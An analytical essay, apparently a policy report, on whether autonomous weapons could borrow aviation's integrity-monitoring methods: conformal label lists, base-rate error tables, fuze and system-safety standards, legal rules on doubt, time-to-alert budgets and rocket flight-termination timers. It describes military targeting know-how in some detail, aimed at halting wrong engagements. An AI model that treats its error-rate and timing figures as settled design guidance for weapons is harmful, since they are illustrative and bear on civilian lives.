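ICAO's Annex 15 classifies each item of aeronautical data by the harm that a corrupted value could do. Earlier editions allowed a corruption probability of 1 in 100 million for critical data such as runway threshold coordinates, 1 in 100,000 for essential data and 1 in 1,000 for routine data. RTCA's standard DO-200 requires companies that process the data to control its accuracy, origin and timeliness. Publishers update the data on a 28-day cycle. The data block for a satellite approach with vertical guidance also includes a checksum, a number calculated from the other values, so the aircraft's equipment can reject the block if it has changed by accident.

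A fixed update cycle would address the kind of fault reported at Minab. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, an entry left unchecked for ten years has an 18 per cent chance of being out of date. To keep that chance below 1 in 1,000, analysts would have to recheck each entry no more than 18 days before using it. The weapon or its planning software could enforce this limit by rejecting any target whose entry was last checked earlier than that. Sari cites a British military manual that requires constant review of target lists, with the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves out.

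A checksum would not have saved the embassy, because data integrity in ICAO's sense means that nobody has lost or altered a value since its origin, so a location that was wrong from the start passes. Aviation deals with errors at the origin through surveys and, for many new procedures, test flights. Surveyors can't visit an enemy's building, and the enemy has good reason to conceal what it is for, whereas airports want pilots to know where the runway is.

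The air controller's mistake in Afghanistan is even harder to catch this way, because the coordinates were recent and accurate, and a checksum would have matched. The coordinates lacked a label tying them to the Taliban position.

### A list of labels with a known error rate

Conformal prediction can produce the list of possible classes that the weapon would compare with the permitted ones. Zouzou and colleagues used it for boxes around runways, but it also works with labels. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. The method works with an existing classifier without changing it.

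The designer first collects N calibration images that the classifier was not trained on and whose true labels are known. For each image, the designer computes a score that is high when the classifier does badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. Next, the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k as a threshold. For an allowed miss rate a, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to warn of danger in a test flight, gives the position as

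k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the list includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an allowed miss rate of 5 per cent, k is 95. If the 95th score is 0.80, the list includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.20.

| Classifier's probabilities for a new image | List | Response |
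|---|---|---|
| Tank 0.97, others 0.03 in total | Tank | Continue |
| Tank 0.55, self-propelled gun 0.30, lorry 0.15 | Tank, self-propelled gun | Continue if both are permitted |
| Tank 0.60, lorry 0.35, bus 0.05 | Tank, lorry | Halt |
| Six labels between 0.15 and 0.19 | Empty | Halt |

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models and interprets the lists in the same way. A list with several labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty list means the case is too unusual for any of the classes.

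The list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − a, provided the new image is the same sort of case as the calibration images. Under that condition, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore lands above position k with probability at most 1 − k/(N + 1), which is no more than a. The argument does not depend on how the network works.

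The conformal guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new image in among the calibration images would make no statistical difference. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024), which labels images recorded in many wavelengths, makes the guarantee conditional on this. The condition is hard to rely on in war, because an enemy who builds decoys deliberately supplies cases unlike the calibration images. Zouzou and colleagues mention variants that allow for such changes, but the designer then has to assume how large the change can be.

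The number of calibration images limits how low the error rate can be set. Position k can't be higher than N, so N must be at least 1/a − 1. A miss rate of 1 in 100 needs 99 images, and 1 in 10,000 needs 9,999. The 2 in 10 million allowed for a landing approach would need about 5 million. With fewer images, no finite threshold meets the requirement, and the list has to include every label. This resembles an infinite protection level, because the weapon could never continue. With exactly the minimum number, the threshold is the worst score in the collection, so one mislabelled photograph could put nearly every class on every list.

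Published results use much looser rates. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) set a target of 90 per cent for outlines of vehicles and came close to it. That target allows 1 miss in 10, and it applies to the vehicle's outline, not its type. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to aerial images with few labelled examples. Labelled examples of enemy equipment are likely to be even scarcer, because it is rarely photographed.

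Bruvik and colleagues point out that conformal bounds on a camera's pose don't include a list of faults or divide the integrity risk among them. The same is true of label lists. The method can cover mistakes whose causes nobody understands, as long as they occur as often in use as in calibration, but it can't add a margin for a particular fault that was absent from the calibration images.

### When military vehicles are rare

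*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) states that the guarantee is an average over the test and calibration data. It therefore doesn't apply separately to each class. If 1 vehicle in 50 is military and the allowed miss rate is 2 per cent, the list could leave out the true label for every military vehicle and still meet the guarantee.

The average can also hide the more dangerous error. A recogniser might detect 99 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly declare 1 per cent of civilian vehicles to be military. Among 10,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military, it would correctly declare 198 and wrongly declare 98. About a third of the declared targets would be civilian, although the recogniser classifies 99 per cent of all vehicles correctly.

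For a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and a military share m, the share of declared targets that are wrong is

f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + d·m]

| Military share of vehicles | Correct declarations per 10,000 vehicles | Wrong declarations | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 50 | 198 | 98 | 33 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 91 per cent |

The recogniser is the same in every row, but its declarations become almost worthless when it is moved from a tank battle to a busy road, and nothing in its images would reveal the change. A weapon therefore needs an estimate of the share of vehicles that are military, as well as the recogniser's error rates. An enemy can lower that share by withdrawing its vehicles.

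Requiring a second network to agree would help only modestly. With Bugaud's correlation of 0.53, this check would leave 52 of the 98 wrong declarations, and about a fifth of the declared targets would still be civilian.

Conformal prediction can do better if the designer calibrates it on civilian vehicles alone. It then limits how often a civilian vehicle's list leaves out its true class. If 1 in 50 vehicles is military, keeping wrong declarations to 1 in 100 means that this can happen to no more than 1 in 4,900 civilian vehicles, and calibrating to that limit takes about 4,900 independent civilian vehicles. A test programme could collect that many, but it would need about 100,000 if only 1 in 1,000 vehicles were military.

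### The parts of verification that a sensor can measure

Labelling a target correctly is only part of the check that the law requires. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four elements. The table pairs each element with what a weapon could measure and with official and press accounts of the strikes.

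| Element | What a weapon could measure | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Shape, heat, radio emissions, location | Belgrade, where officers estimated the location from street numbers |
| Reliability assessment | Age of the data, agreement between sensors, fit to a stored profile | Minab, where the intelligence was reportedly out of date |
| Legal characterisation (deciding whether such an object is a military objective) | Nothing directly | None of the three |
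| Individuation (confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was verified) | Location, unbroken tracking, match to the profile | Afghanistan, where the coordinates belonged to the controller |

Reliability assessment is closest to integrity monitoring. Sari cites Danish military guidance that intelligence on a target should include several types of information, preferably independent ones. RAIM uses surplus satellites on the same principle. The landmark-matching bound suits individuation when the weapon has a short list of objects to tell apart. Legal characterisation has no measurement error to bound, because it is a judgment about the facts. People can make that judgment beforehand for a whole category, so that the weapon only has to determine whether an object belongs to it.

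How well this works depends on the category. Sari's first example is based on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and aborts automatically if the radar stops transmitting. The signal the Harpy measures also defines the category. If the library is complete and the signals differ by much more than the measurement error, a designer could calculate the chance of a wrong match, as with the posts.

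The other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what targets look like. In normal use, an operator assigns each bomb a target, but Sari considers a version that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle. Such a weapon relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Its total error then has two parts:

P(wrong target) = P(wrong label) + P(right label, but not a lawful target)

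Calibration images can bound the first term under the conditions above. They contain no information about the second unless the labellers also recorded what each vehicle was being used for. Sari points out that if the software keeps adjusting its own target profiles, the line between applying people's legal judgment and replacing it blurs.

Sari also argues that the duty of verification lasts until someone or something has identified the specific object, so an operator who sends a weapon to search for targets can't complete verification before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete it by then. On Sari's reading, the expected harm to nearby civilians also can't be assessed until the weapon has selected its target. The weapon would then need to recognise the people and buildings around a tank as well as the tank, and each recognition would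 need its own error bound.

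## How much risk of a wrong engagement is acceptable

A halt trigger modelled on aviation needs an allowed failure rate. Armed forces already use numerical limits, some very strict, but the best-known ones concern shells that explode too early or fragments that fly too far, not how often a weapon may attack the wrong object.

### Fuzes and the figure of one in a million

A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell or missile, and it must not do so while soldiers are carrying the weapon or standing next to the gun. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an American standard for fuze design, limits the rate of safety failures in each phase.

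| Phase | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence begins | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Before a shell leaves the barrel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limits apply only until safe separation, when the weapon is far enough away that an explosion no longer endangers the people who launched it. After that, the fuze should work. The limits protect the weapon's own side and don't address whether it hits a launcher or a bus. The current version, the US military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), likewise covers only fuzes and their safety devices.

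Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, traces the figure of one in a million to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, an American weapons laboratory, quoting the minutes. The participants wanted a reasonably good chance that nobody would die in firing the entire stockpile of an item. Two independent safety features in a fuze could each fail once in 2,500 times and together still meet a target of one in five million. For a stockpile of a million shells, that target gives an 82 per cent chance of no accident.

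As with Raytheon's fault tree, the calculation depends on the two features failing independently. If 1 per cent of the failures in one feature also disabled the other, the pair would fail about once in 240,000 times, well short of the target. The fuze standard calls for engineers to look for shared causes of failure with fault trees, and to verify the failure rates by test and analysis as far as practical, which does not require firing three million shells.

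Gladstone notes that one in a million is far stricter than risks people accept in ordinary life, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in traffic each year. The limit is stricter because soldiers can accept enemy fire but not injury from failures of their own weapons. In peacetime, firing ranges use the same figure for the chance that a projectile or fragment lands where someone is standing.

### Risk levels that somebody has to sign for

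The broadest American safety standard for weapons is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which applies to any military system. The department amended it in 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Engineers list the hazards, give each a severity and a probability, and read the risk level from a matrix. Any hazard that could kill is rated catastrophic, regardless of how many people it would kill.

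The most remote probability level, "improbable", generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic hazard at that level still counts as a medium risk, and it keeps a risk rating unless it is eliminated. The standard also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk, which it defines as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The matrix therefore helps determine who must approve a weapon, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of wrong engagements.

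A wrong engagement, such as hitting a bus instead of a missile launcher, could fit the standard's definition of a mishap, which includes unintentional death. But the definition doesn't mention target identification, so a programme could treat recognition as a performance issue and leave it out of the hazard list. The standard also treats software differently from hardware. It grades software by how much control it has and how severe a failure would be, then prescribes how thoroughly to analyse and test it. A recogniser could go through that analysis and testing without anyone stating its error rate.

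McAllister and Turner say in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that a committee chose the standard's probability levels. The levels jump from one in a thousand to one in a million because there were too few categories for tenfold steps, and one in a million came from munitions work and seemed "unapproachable". A number chosen so casually can still be useful, but a weapon programme couldn't cite it as evidence of what the public would tolerate.

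### Distances from friendly troops and from civilians

American manuals for calling in artillery and air strikes list a risk-estimate distance for each weapon. At the usual distance, a friendly soldier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of incapacitation. A ground commander can ask for a closer strike but must personally accept the risk.

These distances apply only when the weapon is aimed at the enemy. They would not have helped the air controller near Kandahar who gave a B-52 crew the controller's own coordinates, because nobody knew that the distance from the soldiers to the aim-point was zero.

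To assess the risk to civilians, American planners use collateral damage estimation. Following an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they estimate how far a weapon's effects reach and what buildings and people lie within that area. They can then choose a smaller warhead, a different angle or a different time. The estimate does not cover malfunctions or passers-by whom planners could not have known about.

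The method deals with mistaken identity before the calculation begins. Planners must positively identify the object, which the instruction defines as reasonable certainty that it is a legitimate military target. Reasonable certainty has no set percentage. Once planners have made the identification, the rest of the estimate treats it as correct, so a school mistaken for a naval base adds nothing to the expected civilian deaths.

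### What the law does with doubt

Additional Protocol I has two rules about doubt. Under article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, for military action must presume that it is not.

Neither article states how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The United States has not joined the protocol, but since 2023 its *Law of War Manual* has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

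Read literally, article 52(3) also fits recognition software rather badly. It covers doubt about how a known civilian object is being used, such as whether a school has become a barracks. If a weapon can't tell a bus from a launcher, the doubt is about what the object is. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, reads the articles more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), and says that errors in identifying targets raise concerns under both. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target would cover this kind of doubt in any case.

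Article 57(2)(b) is the closest the protocol comes to a halt trigger. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The rule takes effect when evidence shows that the attack is wrong, whereas an integrity alert stops a navigation receiver when it can no longer show that its position is good enough. A drop in a target recogniser's confidence alone might therefore not trigger the rule.

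It also matters to whom the mistake becomes apparent. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal action without human input. The weapon's camera might record a school sign that the software has no category for and no person has seen. A designer would have to decide beforehand which observations count as making a mistake apparent, which is much the same task as writing a halt trigger.

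### Whether certainty can be a number

Lawyers disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue that it depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm that a mistake would do. On this view, attacking a launcher that is about to fire on a city might require less evidence than attacking a parked supply lorry. Adil Haque, in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), objects to relying on such weighing and argues that soldiers need a minimum level of confidence before they may deliberately kill someone. A minimum is easier to express as a number than a standard that changes with every attack.

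Recognition software compares a score with a threshold before a weapon acts, so somebody has to choose a number even if the commander's orders require only "reasonable certainty". An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.9 has made a legal and moral decision that lawyers might never review. The requirement should be an explicit number because testers cannot fail a weapon for missing a standard as vague as "reasonable". They could test the weapon against a number before it entered service, and auditors could compare that number with the weapon's record afterwards.

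The main objection is that one figure for acceptable risk can't suit every attack. Trumbull imagines a drone that identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but also mistakes 1 in 10 school buses for armoured vehicles. Using it in a town by day seems unacceptable. At night the recogniser would be just as unreliable, but the risk to children would be lower because few would be on the buses and the operator could keep the drone at least 500 feet from schools, where most buses would be parked. Trumbull concludes that the weapon's lawfulness depends on its capabilities, its use and its surroundings, and that the law doesn't demand certainty.

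This objection rules out a single universal figure, but not separate figures for different settings. Aviation has different alert limits for an ocean crossing and a landing, and a weapon could have different limits for open sea, an empty desert and a town. Someone would still have to decide which limit applied, and commanders under pressure might choose the most permissive one.

A more serious worry is that people will treat a permitted error rate as permission to make errors. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, while planners could go ahead with strikes below that number. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had checked a sample of the people whom its Lavender software marked as militants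 and found it right about 90 per cent of the time. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army then let them adopt the software's lists with very little checking. The army denied this and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, measuring an error rate of about 1 in 10 led the army to check less.

Aviation avoids this problem by applying its allowance of 2 in 10 million per approach only to failures that the monitor misses. The allowance never entitles a crew to continue after an alert. A rule for weapons could work the same way. Any recognised doubt about a particular object would stop the attack, as articles 50 and 52 suggest, and the numerical limit would apply only to errors that gave no warning. This seems to be the best way to reconcile a numerical limit with the law, but someone would still need the authority to enforce the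 halt when the risk figure looked reassuring.

### Ten mistakes in ten thousand engagements

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends largely on how many engagements planners expect. McKendree and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 as their example for a single weapon, and a commander with one weapon and one target might well accept that rate. Over 10,000 engagements, it would produce about ten wrong engagements. The table assumes that errors are independent.

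| Allowed rate per engagement | Expected wrong engagements in 10,000 | Chance of none | Clean trials needed to show the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90 per cent | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 99 per cent | 3 million |

The designers who met at Picatinny in 1965 derived an acceptable failure rate from the size of the stockpile. If planners did the same for 10,000 autonomous engagements and wanted a 95 per cent chance of no wrong engagement, they would need an error rate of about 1 in 195,000 engagements. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take almost 600,000 independent encounters without an error.

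Aviation also accepts some risk. If each of the 37.9 million flights that IATA counted in 2024 had ended in an LPV-200 approach at exactly the allowed risk, seven or eight would have involved a misleading position. Most of those flights would probably still have ended safely, because a crew can notice the error or the aircraft may miss every obstacle anyway, but a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle leaves no similar chance of avoiding harm.

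The choice of unit can also hide risk. McAllister and Turner note that an earlier edition of the system safety standard applied its probability levels to an individual item, not to the fleet, and that the edition before it didn't specify which. A rate per item is the same as a rate per engagement for a munition that destroys itself when it attacks, but a drone that attacks 100 times in its life, with a rate of 1 wrong engagement in 1,000, has a nearly 1 in 10 chance of at least one wrong engagement.

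A searching weapon complicates this further because it assesses many objects for each one it attacks. If Trumbull's drone passes 20 school buses before it finds a tank, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of attacking a bus first. If only one drone in 50 meets a bus, and meets only one, the chance is 1 in 500. Planners therefore need to know the error rate per object, the number of objects each weapon is likely to meet and the number of weapons they intend to launch. Under a limit on the whole campaign, they would have to multiply these together, and tighten the limit if commanders launched more weapons than planned.

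### Who bears the risk and who accepts it

Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the flight. The regulator that sets the allowed risk usually answers to a government that they or their fellow passengers can vote out. People on a bus beneath a drone that is searching for targets have made no such choice, and most of them gain nothing from the attack.

The military standards reflect a similar difference. They set a limit of one in a million to protect a soldier who handles a shell. Under the system safety standard, a user representative must agree before an authority accepts any serious or high risk, but no one represents the bus passengers. For tests, the user representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed.

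American rules for commercial rocket launches set two limits on the risk to people who gain nothing from the activity. To protect people living under the flight path, no individual member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury from a launch. To limit the total harm, the expected number of casualties among the general public must also stay below 1 in 10,000 per launch. A weapon that wrongly attacked a car with one occupant once in every 1,000 engagements would exceed the second limit tenfold. These figures can't simply be applied to war, where the law tolerates some incidental harm to civilians, but it would make sense to set both kinds of limit for weapons too.

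A reasonable counterargument is that civilians may be safer with an imperfect autonomous weapon than with human crews who make more mistakes. Suppose that human crews attack the wrong object once in 200 engagements and an autonomous weapon does so once in 1,000. Replacing the crews with the weapon would cut the mistakes in 10,000 engagements from 50 to 10. But if the weapon is so cheap that the army fights five times as many engagements, the number of mistakes returns to 50. Testing the argument would require a measured error rate for human crews in comparable conditions, which armed forces rarely publish.

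In the United States, the numerical limit could come from the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who already oversees risk thresholds for these weapons, or from Congress. But the Senate committee draft described by the Arms Control Association gives no figure and calls only for weapons robust enough to "minimize failures". It would at least create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) also suggests a database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, and formal rules for investigating unintended engagements. Outsiders with access to such records could check whether a stated rate was true. Without the records, only the office that set the limit would know whether the weapon met it.

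### Treaty drafts that mention stopping but not how sure to be

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and spent the three years to September 2026 working on possible rules. One provision in the group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes close to a halt trigger. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

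The provision does not specify what should trigger the mechanism. A timer that disarmed a drone after 24 hours would satisfy it, even if the drone attacked buses during that time. A remote off switch with no automatic trigger would also satisfy it, because of the "and/or". The draft also calls for realistic testing and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It does not set an acceptable failure rate, but a cap on engagements would at least limit the opportunities for error. For example, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 engagements, 200 weapons limited to five engagements each would make about one mistake in total.

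The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. In an automatic United Nations transcript from the final week of talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia's delegate welcomes safeguards on reliability and bias in a revised draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the adopted report "significantly watered down". In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that, in its view, the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards.

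The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty based on this work. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Since they decide by consensus, any one of them could block a numerical limit.

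## Time-to-alert, and what happens when assurance is lost

A limit on wrong engagements does little good if the weapon detects a mistake too late to stop. Aviation also limits how long an alert can take, and on an approach down to 200 feet this time-to-alert is six seconds.

ESA's Navipedia defines time-to-alert as the time from when the navigation system goes out of tolerance until the equipment gives the alert. The six seconds therefore include detection, which may come well after the system goes out of tolerance, but not the pilot's reaction.

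Engineers use two definitions of "out of tolerance". *Advanced RAIM* defines it as an error that exceeds the alert limit. Satellite-based augmentation systems use ground stations to check the navigation satellites and relay warnings through another satellite. On precise approaches, these systems start the time-to-alert clock earlier, when the error exceeds the protection level. With a protection level of 20 metres and an alert limit of 35 metres, an error of 25 metres starts the clock only under the second definition.

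Under either definition, an error that ends within six seconds needs no alert, because the aircraft has time to recover. A weapon that misidentifies a bus for the last three seconds before impact does not have that time.

*Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, breaks down the six-second time-to-alert for EGNOS, the European augmentation system. In the worst case, the error begins just after a measurement, so a second passes before the next one. The finished warning may wait another second for its broadcast slot, and the broadcast itself takes a second. The aircraft's equipment has 0.8 seconds to display the alert. That leaves about 2.2 seconds for the ground network to process the measurements and pass them on. Faster computers, better links and more frequent measurements could cut the total to four seconds. A new type of short warning message could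 bring it near 2.5, but would require new receivers.

### Why six seconds is enough

An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 3.8 metres a second. If it starts at a height of 200 feet (61 metres), it loses 23 metres in six seconds, which is more than a third of its height. In 15 seconds it would lose nearly all of its height.

Less demanding operations allow more time for an alert. *Primary Civil Aviation Concerns with GPS*, a chapter of a 1996 American military introduction to GPS equipment, explains that the allowed delay can change with the phase of flight, depending on how close the aircraft is to hazards. ICAO's Annex 10 allows ten seconds on an approach with basic vertical guidance, 15 seconds near an airport and five minutes over the ocean. An airliner cruising at 250 metres a second on a course that is wrong by three degrees drifts about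 four kilometres sideways in five minutes, still inside the 7.4-kilometre alert limit. The figure for satellites probably came from Annex 10's rule for basic instrument landing systems, which gives the glide path transmitter six seconds to stop sending a faulty signal.

These times are sufficient only because the crew has something safe to do when the alert comes. On an approach, the crew can fly the missed approach, a published route for climbing away from the runway clear of obstacles. Crews review it before they start down, practise it in simulators and carry enough fuel to try again or land elsewhere. The FAA's instrument flying handbook, as quoted by Code7700, calls the moment of choosing between landing and a missed approach the most critical period of an instrument approach. Until then, a crew that receives an alert can climb away before working out whether the position is really wrong.

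A weapon's nearest equivalents are to disarm itself or steer to a safe area, as in Raytheon's design. Each becomes impossible at some point before impact, so the designer has to count back from that point to set the time-to-alert.

### Counting back from the last safe moment

Suppose a munition dives towards a vehicle at 50 metres a second and must finish disarming at least two seconds before impact. Partway down, the camera gets a clearer view, and the vehicle looks less like a missile launcher. The figures below are invented.

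| Step | Automatic stop | Asking an operator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera collects enough images to reveal the doubt | 1 s | 1 s |
| The software processes them and raises an alert | 1 s | 1 s |
| The picture and the question reach the operator | None | 2 s |
| The operator looks and decides | None | 10 s |
| The answer returns to the weapon | None | 1 s |
| The weapon disarms | 1 s | 1 s |
| Margin before impact | 2 s | 2 s |
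| Total | 5 s | 18 s |

At 50 metres a second, the weapon can stop itself if the evidence appears at least 250 metres from the target, but there is time to consult an operator only if the evidence appears at least 900 metres away. If the doubt arises 12 seconds before impact, the operator's answer arrives three seconds after impact. If the camera can't tell a bus from a launcher beyond 800 metres, the operator can't answer a question about that distinction in time during the dive.

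A munition that keeps diving while it waits for the operator's answer is already continuing the engagement, which US policy doesn't allow without the operator's input, so it has to break off the dive first or treat silence as a refusal. A loitering munition can circle while the operator looks at the picture, but a fast missile usually can't, so soon after launch its only option is to terminate the engagement.

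Allowing the operator ten seconds is also optimistic if that figure is an average. If half of all decisions take longer, half of the answers to questions sent 18 seconds before impact come too late. If 1 decision in 20 takes more than 25 seconds, the doubt must arise 33 seconds before impact, or 1,650 metres from the target, for 19 answers out of 20 to come in time. The delay grows further if one person supervises several weapons. If five weapons send questions at once and each answer takes ten seconds, the operator doesn't reach the last question for 40 seconds.

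Designers would do better to ask for the operator's approval earlier, while the weapon is still circling, and to use only the automatic stop during the dive. They could shorten a decision made during the dive by giving the operator less to look at, but an approval given in two seconds is hardly an independent check.

### Rockets that end their own flight

Launch operators have long had to work with delays this short. If a rocket veers towards a town, a flight safety system destroys it or shuts down its engines. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command. According to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the ground team has three to five seconds to abort, which leaves about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* (2024) puts the typical human reaction time alone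 at three to five seconds.

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), which explains one accepted way to meet the American launch rules, likewise treats the human delay as usually the largest delay and one of the least certain. Officers tend to react more slowly when the rocket looked healthy just before the failure. The agency wants launch operators to measure the delay in simulated failures, starting when the display shows a violation. A weapon programme could test its own operators the same way, including in cases where the target had looked convincing until the last moment.

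An autonomous system carries the rules on board, so neither a radio link nor a person adds to the delay. The remaining hardware delays are typically under a second. People write and approve the rules before launch. The launch regulations apply to both kinds of system. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *Safety criteria* requires the system to abort if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a flight safety limit, or if the rocket approaches conditions likely to disable the abort system and could go on to cross a limit. The second condition would be sensible for weapons too, since a halt trigger is useless once the weapon can no longer carry out the halt.

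The rules require the onboard abort system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence where a failure could do the most harm, and the American test ranges' standard sets a similar figure. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that reliability through testing alone would take about 3,000 trials of the whole system without a failure. Engineers instead combine redundancy, component tests and analysis, much as navigation engineers do for integrity.

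### How long a rocket may fly without tracking

The system must also abort when the tracking data become invalid and further flight could cross a limit. It normally waits before doing so, because the cause may be a brief sensor dropout on a healthy rocket rather than a tumbling rocket. The FAA points out that destroying a healthy rocket raises the risk to the public, even over open sea, where there are ships and aircraft. The rules forbid limits that would make an abort more dangerous than continued flight.

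The solution is a countdown that starts when all tracking data disappear, and the system aborts if it reaches zero. To set the timer for a rocket on its planned path, engineers simulate failures that begin at many points along that path. They discard the cases where the rocket breaks up by itself before reaching a boundary, and calculate how long it takes to reach the boundary in each of the others. The shortest time in each group of similar failures becomes the longest permitted loss of data.

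If the simulated failures at one point in the flight take 7.8, 9.6 and 12 seconds to reach a boundary, the timer is set to seven seconds, the shortest of these times rounded down. Engineers then compare this with ordinary dropouts, because the timer should be long enough to be 99 per cent confident that the data will have returned. Seven seconds is enough if that takes four, but if it takes ten, the operator has to refine the analysis, move the limits or change the mission.

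A rocket that has strayed from its planned path but could still complete a useful mission gets less time. In the FAA's simple method, the timer equals the expected time to regain the signal, normally a second or less. A rocket that was beyond saving when the data disappeared gets no time, unless its debris would fall on a populated area. Some autonomous systems can't determine which of these situations they were in, so engineers must assume that the rocket was already at a limit and use the shortest time from there to a populated area.

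The older American rule, *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006), set the permitted interval as the shortest time a rocket under power could take to go from normal flight to a point where its debris could reach a protected area. NASA engineers call this interval "green time", and Tech Briefs describes a version for autonomous systems that adapts to the rocket's trajectory.

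The same calculation could apply to a weapon that briefly loses sight of its target. Suppose a tank drives behind a building, a civilian lorry is 60 metres from it, and each can move at ten metres a second. They could reach the same spot in three seconds. After that, location alone is not enough to identify a vehicle coming out from behind the building as the tank. The weapon's green time is three seconds, and if the tank stays hidden longer, the weapon has to identify the vehicle again or halt. This works only if the weapon identified the target correctly before losing sight of it and has data on the lorry.

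Aborting is also simpler for a rocket, because most launches pass over sea or empty land. If a rocket loses its data above a populated area, the FAA advises waiting to abort until a normally flying rocket would have passed the area. A halt triggered above a town raises a similar problem for a munition, which might do best to disarm immediately but keep flying until it is past the town.

### Valid until disproved, or invalid until confirmed

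The countdown is a compromise between the two defaults available to Raytheon's inventors, which were to stop unless a check succeeds or to continue unless one fails. These defaults differ only when the check returns no result.

The military *NAVSTAR GPS User Equipment Introduction* (1996) gives different defaults for different users. Where lives depend on the position, the user may need to treat it as invalid until a check confirms its integrity. A weapons delivery system might instead treat the position as valid until a check shows a failure, because the remaining loss of integrity would be "a minor overall detriment to weapon effectiveness" compared with losing the use of the weapon.

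For accidental GPS faults, the document's figures support a reasonable argument against stopping every weapon that can't check its position. A receiver with only four measurements can calculate its position but can't check it. In one study of a military receiver, the check was available 97.55 per cent of the time worldwide when the worst combination of three of the 24 satellites was missing. Out of 10,000 weapons released at random times and places in those conditions, about 245 would be unable to check their positions. The introduction also allows for up to 18 hours of major satellite failures a year, or about one hour in 490. If failures are no more common when the check is unavailable, only about one in 490 of the weapons without a check would have a bad position. Stopping all of them would waste hundreds of good weapons for each stray it prevented.

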